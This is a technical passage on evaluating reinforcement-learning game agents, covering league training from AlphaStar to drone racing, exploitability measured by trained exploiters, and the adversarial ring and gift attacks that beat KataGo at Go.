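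Han and colleagues responded by adding new kinds of exploiter. Some started from imitation agents tuned to one of six strategies or units, such as an attack with workers. Others could continue from an earlier exploiter that was still winning 20% to 50% of its games against the main agent. They also added rules to help the main agent learn basic counters, and a penalty that kept its policy close to its previous checkpoint.

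The researchers trained each version for a week and measured relative population performance against the league that had copied AlphaStar's recipe, once for the whole league and once for the main agents alone. The new exploiters barely improved the whole league's score but clearly improved the main agents' score, which is the one that matters if only a main agent will be used. Reporting the two scores separately removes the ambiguity in AlphaStar's league-wide figures.

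The researchers measured variety directly by counting the units, buildings and upgrades that appeared in the exploiters' matches on the last day of training. They also tested how the main agent from the longer run responded to different attacks. For example, it built anti-aircraft units against an air attack, and more units that can detect hidden enemies against an opponent that fights from underground. Unit counts are an imperfect measure because two agents can build the same army and use it differently, but they would have revealed the collapse into one early attack.

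Han and colleagues also counted the units in AlphaStar's published games against people and found that it built only four main types in all of its Zerg-against-Zerg games. The sample is small and the strategy was evidently effective, but AlphaStar did not need much variety in that matchup to be rated in the top 0.2% of players.

The final system trained for 57 days. On the last day, the main agent won more than half of its games against every checkpoint in its league except a few of the most recent exploiters. The agent and slightly earlier versions of it won 35 of 36 games against four expert players. Each player had to play at least three games in a row, which allowed some adaptation, but the two highest-ranked players played only seven and five games. The only player to win a game said that the agent was poor at handling several things at once.

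### League-trained agents in 2026

More recent studies have used leagues in other games and tested the agents against a wider range of opponents. In the Exploding Kittens study, Ananda Kumar compared two training recipes that differed in one setting. The first chose opponents freely from a pool of fixed players and the agent's own past versions. The second required at least 40% of games to be against the fixed players. The table shows the average results of the agents from each recipe that reached the top 20:

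| | Free choice | At least 40% fixed opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Average place among the top 20 | 14.0 | 17.7 |
| Win rate against two language models | 85.2% | 92.7% |
| Win rate against a random player | 89.7% | 93.9% |
| Win rate against a rule-based bot | 95.4% | 97.3% |

The second recipe produced weaker agents by the first measure and stronger ones by the other three. But the agents had trained against the random player and the rule-based bot, so only the language models provide a held-out test. Across all 20 agents, rank in the tournament had almost no correlation with rank against the language models (−0.12). One reason may be that all 20 had qualified as the strongest agents, so they differed little in general skill. Each setting had only one training run, so chance could explain the difference between the recipes.

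The study also warns against using the ratings a league computes during training. Each run rated its agents against its own changing pool, so the rating curves could not be compared between runs, and they did not match the ratings Ananda Kumar fitted afterwards.

#### Racing drones

In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) trained drones to race in groups of up to four. The learner's opponents came from its own past checkpoints in three-quarters of draws and from a fixed league of 20 policies in the rest. Four of the league policies had trained alone and ignored other drones, and the other 16 had trained in groups.

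For the main test, the researchers took four checkpoints from each of five training methods, drew 1,000 combinations of opponents, and ran 64 races with each. They measured lap times, crashes and finishing places instead of Elo. Drones trained alone won most often and had the fastest average lap, at 4.93 seconds, but they failed to finish most of their races. League-trained drones averaged 4.96 seconds and finished more often than those from any other method, so which of the two is better depends on whether only first place counts.

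The league-trained drones had some advantage in this test because they had practised against policies from two of the other four methods. A separate test removed this advantage by having each drone race against copies of itself. Drones from the group-trained method almost never collided with the partners they had trained with, since each had learned to keep to its own line, but against copies of themselves they completed only about 60% of the race on average. League-trained drones completed about 90% in groups of four, the size they had trained in, and 56% in groups of eight.

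Geles and colleagues also raced real drones against a five-time Swiss champion. In five one-on-one races, the league-trained drone completed every lap, while the champion flew an average of 53% of the distance before crashing. Five races are too few to show whether the champion could have learned to exploit the drone's habits.

Some studies test a finished agent by training a new opponent against it. *Learning to Contest* (2026) used this test on agents that share a resource that one of them may try to take. League-trained agents were less exploitable than agents trained against one fixed adversary, with scores of 1.20–1.51 compared with 1.90–2.24. An unprotected group scores 6.

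#### Strong play without a league

An agent trained without a league can also do well in demanding tests. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent for an online strategy game in which players see only the area around their own territory. The agent's only training opponent was its current self. It came first in all ten weekly standings during two months on the public one-on-one ladder, winning 82.5% of 1,147 rated games.

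This is consistent with AlphaStar's ablations, in which self-play also scored well on Elo. The ladder result shows that the agent was strong against the players it met, but not whether it had forgotten how to beat some of its earlier versions.

The agent also played long series against the two strongest human players, a kind of test that AlphaStar's ladder games left out. Both players had many chances to adapt, but the agent still won 189–67 (74% of games) and 32–18 (64%).

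The total score of a series does not show whether the human was catching up, so evaluators should also report the results in order. In a series of 256 games, a drop of about 11 percentage points in the agent's win rate between the first half and the second would be two standard errors. In a series of 50 games, the drop would have to be about 27 points.

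## Training opponents to find an agent's weaknesses

The two strongest Generals.io players played a combined 306 games against the agent without finding a reliable way to beat it. This is good evidence that the agent is strong, but people can try only a limited number of ideas, and the agent may have a weakness that no human player would look for. An evaluator can search more widely by training an opponent solely to beat the agent.

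A fixed set of evaluators cannot reveal an agent's worst weaknesses, because it almost certainly does not include the most damaging opponent possible. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) notes that an agent can do well against fixed baselines by exploiting their particular flaws while remaining easy to exploit itself.

### Freezing the agent and training against it

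The test has three steps:

1. Freeze the agent.
2. Train an exploiter against the frozen agent alone.
3. Choose the exploiter's best checkpoint, play a new set of matches, and report its win rate together with the computation spent on training it.

When an agent is frozen, it is part of the exploiter's environment, so any standard single-agent algorithm can train the exploiter. The exploiters in AlphaStar's league had a similar task, but their targets kept learning.

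In a symmetric zero-sum game, where no opponent averages more than 50% against equilibrium play,

exploitability = (highest score of any possible opponent) − 50%

Training may not find the strongest opponent against an agent, so the trained opponent's score gives only a lower bound on the agent's exploitability. If the opponent scores 70%, exploitability is at least 20 percentage points. A score of 40% gives no useful bound, because a copy of the agent would score 50%.

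Searching for exploiters by several methods gives a tighter bound on an agent's exploitability than using one. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) trains three exploiters by different methods and reports the strongest. As with checkpoints, the strongest exploiter should then play new matches.

### How good are the searches?

Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, developed a general method for two-player zero-sum games. Their exploiter combines a neural network with a tree search, which examines possible continuations before each move. The search uses the frozen agent's policy to predict its replies and, in card games, to infer which cards it is likely to hold.

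In two small games, Leduc poker and Liar's Dice, Timbers and colleagues could compare the exploiter with an exact best response, and it gained between 86% and almost 100% of the possible amount. In a much larger version of poker, they tested it on simple players whose exploitability they could calculate by hand. Against a random player, it found 99% of the exploitability, while an older method based on a hand-written poker rule found 65%. Against a player that always calls, the new method found only 69% and the old one 99%, because the hand-written rule assumes that the opponent will call. Each method missed about a third of the exploitability in one of these tests, so neither is safe to use alone.

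A strong player is a poor substitute for an opponent trained to exploit the agent. In Leduc poker, a nearly unexploitable program beat a learned agent but won only 30% of what a best response would have won. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026) similarly argues that a perfect Connect Four solver plays winning moves but does not try to lead the agent into unfamiliar positions where it might blunder. Adding a perfect player to the evaluator set would not measure exploitability either.

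#### When the search fails

Timbers and colleagues also attacked a chess agent they had trained with the AlphaZero method. The exploiter learned to beat a version from early in training, but it never won a game against later versions, so it had no successes to learn from.

The trained exploiter did not learn to beat the later versions of the agent, although other opponents could. Even with search, the final agent could not beat the chess program Stockfish above level 5.

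*How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?* (2026), a study of takeover auctions, shows how to learn more from a search that finds no weakness. In an auction small enough to calculate exploitability exactly, the researchers mixed equilibrium play with random play in different proportions to create policies of known exploitability, then checked whether a trained exploiter recovered the known values. The exploiter could not distinguish values below about 0.01 from zero, so they interpreted a result of zero in the large auction as "below 0.01". This assumes that the search works as well in the large auction as in the small one. In a large game, one could also add a deliberate flaw to a copy of the agent and check whether the search finds it.

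#### Why computation belongs in the result

Exploitability alone can be a crude measure. As Timbers and colleagues point out, a strong chess agent that loses to one clever line of play is as exploitable as an agent that always resigns, because a best response beats both every time. However, the strong agent's weakness takes much more training to find.

The same search can track progress during training. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), exploiters trained against an early checkpoint of a Liar's Poker agent won about 1 unit a round, where winning every round with a successful bid would earn 2. Against much later checkpoints, they won about 0.25. The agent became harder to exploit by this method, although a stronger exploiter might have found new weaknesses in the later checkpoints. Comparing checkpoints is fair only if each exploiter gets the same training budget.

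### A weak player that beats KataGo

In the best-known case, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. The adversary could query KataGo's network to find how it would play in any position, but had no access to the network's weights.

The adversary started from random weights and learned only from its own moves in games against frozen versions of KataGo. Because an untrained adversary would lose every game to the full program, it first played early KataGo checkpoints without search. Whenever it won often enough, it moved on to a later checkpoint or one that searched more deeply. During its own search, the adversary used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies instead of assuming that KataGo would play like the adversary.

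The first adversary was trained with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. It won by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules used in computer Go. Timbers and colleagues had found a similar trick against their own Go agent, and noted that human players would have counted the final position as a win for the agent.

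Wang and colleagues then blocked the trick with a rule about when KataGo may pass, and trained a second adversary. It gets KataGo to build a large group of stones in a ring, then captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The researchers call this a cyclic attack, after the shape of the group, but "ring attack" avoids confusion with cycles of wins.

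The ring attack also works without the new passing rule:

| Positions KataGo examines per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Searching more positions per move helps KataGo, but it is not a practical defence, because at 10 million positions a single move takes over an hour on a powerful home computer. KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 positions per move.

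The adversary plays badly and loses to human amateurs. Wang and colleagues consider this essential to the result, because an adversary that beat everyone would just be a better Go player. KataGo beats the amateurs, the amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. Nash clustering of these three players would put the amateurs in the same cluster as KataGo.

People can use the attack too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the adversary's games and, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. By contrast, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, had a head start when he beat a newer KataGo 2–1 in July 2026, as Kwon Jun-young (2026) reported in the *Segye Ilbo*. Shin got two stones and five hours a game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a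 move, according to the *Yangcheng Evening News* (2026).

#### What a rating would show

Suppose that, in ordinary games, KataGo is rated 2,000 Elo points above an amateur, and the amateur is rated 400 points above the adversary. With a 2,400-point lead, KataGo would be expected to lose to the adversary once in a million games. When KataGo searches 4,096 positions per move, it actually loses to the adversary in 97 games out of 100.

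Adding the adversary to a large pool would hardly change KataGo's rating. If a program wins 99% of its games against opponents who all have the same rating, and one game in a thousand is then against an adversary that it beats only 3% of the time, its rating falls by about 16 points. A program can therefore have a very high Elo rating and still lose reliably to one adversary, and more ordinary matches would not reveal the problem. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before.

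### Attempts to defend KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began running 0.08% of its training games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new network that examined only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, increasing its total training computation by about half, and it won 47% of 400 games against the same network examining 4,096 positions per move. A saved adversary is a fixed evaluator, so each new version of an agent needs a new search for weaknesses.

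*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024; published at AAAI 2025) tested three defences. The first was KataGo's own continued training on attack positions. The second alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small local patterns, with a transformer, in case the local patterns had caused the weakness.

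New adversaries beat all three, though not at every level of search:

| Defended program | New attack | Positions per move | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
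| After nine rounds | Ring, separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, then cannot make the recapture it needs because a rule forbids repeating positions. Training that adversary took 6% of the computation used to train its target. The defences did make attacks harder. For example, the ring attack's win rate against the December 2023 network fell to 27% at 65,536 positions, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research organisation FAR.AI.

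The nine rounds also show that a failed attack can make a defence look stronger than it is. The attackers in rounds five, six and eight did poorly against their targets, but the attacker from round nine beat all of those targets. Tseng and colleagues therefore think the failed attackers had got stuck in training.

Over the nine rounds, the attackers used 18 times as much computation to find new attacks as the defenders used to defend against known ones. Tseng and colleagues suggest that attack methods requiring less computation might eventually allow a program to train against enough variants to become robust.

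KataGo released transformer networks of its own in August 2026. AI Sensei, a Go analysis service that adopted them, reports stronger analysis and fewer misreadings of complicated fights. This is only weak evidence that they resist the ring attack, since KataGo was already superhuman when that attack beat it. Tseng and colleagues tested a different, weaker transformer that they had trained themselves, so finding out whether the new networks share its vulnerability requires a new search.

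Both Go papers suggest that training with a population of agents might produce more robust players. *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms To Foundation Models* (2026) tested this in the fighting game Street Fighter. League training and a related population method usually produced agents that were harder to exploit than one trained in single-player mode, but a trained exploiter still won more than half its games against every agent. The book concludes that none of them was close to equilibrium. However, a win rate above 50% shows only that they were not exactly at equilibrium, and judging how close they were also requires the size of the margin.

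### More Pokémon teams, different weaknesses

*VGC-Bench* measures average strength and exploitability in the same agents. In competitive Pokémon, a good strategy depends heavily on both players' teams. The researchers trained agents with 1, 4, 16 or 64 teams, took the best agent at each size, and had these four play one another. The table gives the win rates of the agent that had trained with one team:

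| Opponent trained with | Using the one team all four agents knew | Using teams none of them knew |
|---|---|---|
| 4 teams | 70% | 41% |
| 16 teams | 74% | 38% |
| 64 teams | 70% | 33% |

Agents trained with more teams did worse with the familiar team but better with unfamiliar ones. Both results are averages, and they rank the agents in opposite orders, so which agent looks best depends on the test.

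The researchers then trained exploiters against the four agents, always using the familiar team. When the exploiters started from random weights, the one-team agent was noticeably harder to beat than the others, so the paper describes agents trained with more teams as more exploitable. Exploiters that started from a network that imitated human players learned to beat all four agents almost every time.

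Together, the two experiments show that all four agents have severe weaknesses, but the one-team agent's are harder to find when an exploiter trains from scratch. This advantage may also be limited to the agent's own team, since no exploiter used a different one. When nearly every agent loses almost 100% of its games to an exploiter, the final win rate cannot rank them, so it is better to compare how much training an exploiter needs to reach a lower win rate, such as 80%.

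### Choosing between average and worst-case strength

A trained exploiter may play very differently from any opponent an agent will meet in use. If an agent serves as a practice partner, or plays strangers once each for low stakes, it should be judged by its average result against realistic opponents. The average also better shows whether training is making progress, because an agent can improve greatly at ordinary play while still having one exploitable line of play.

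Worst-case strength should be the deciding measure when opponents can study a frozen agent, try many attacks, and profit from the one that works. Examples include trading programs and bots that play for money. An agent used in large numbers is also at risk, because a strategy that beats one copy works against every copy.

If an agent is likely to face both ordinary opponents and opponents who know its weakness, one can estimate how often each will appear and compare agents by their average win rates. Suppose agent P wins 90% of games against ordinary opponents but only 5% against those who know its weakness, while agent Q wins 80% and 50%. P has the higher average if fewer than about 18% of games are against opponents who know the agent's weakness.

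Small projects may not have enough computing power to train an adversary. Training the ring adversary took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one V100 graphics processor, about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Timbers and colleagues used 68 of Google's specialised AI chips for a day. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that needs less computation because it searches for situations in which an agent plays badly without training an opponent. It is useful for finding faults, but a fault matters less if no opponent can bring about the situation that exposes it.

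Results also depend on what the exploiter knows about the agent. The ring adversary trained only against KataGo and used KataGo's network to predict replies. It won 6.1% of games against the program Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Keeping an agent's network private may therefore stop a direct copy of an attack, but the human expert understood the idea behind the ring attack and used it to beat Leela Zero as well.

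A report of an exploiter's win rate should include the exploiter's training computation, starting point, and access to the agent, as well as the amount of search each side used. Tseng and colleagues also ask whether the agent makes blunders that a human would avoid, and whether more time to compute its moves prevents them.

The share of opponents who know a weakness can grow quickly. After Wang and colleagues published the ring attack, other players used it to beat several top Go programs. An estimate based on past opponents would have put the share of games with this attack at zero.
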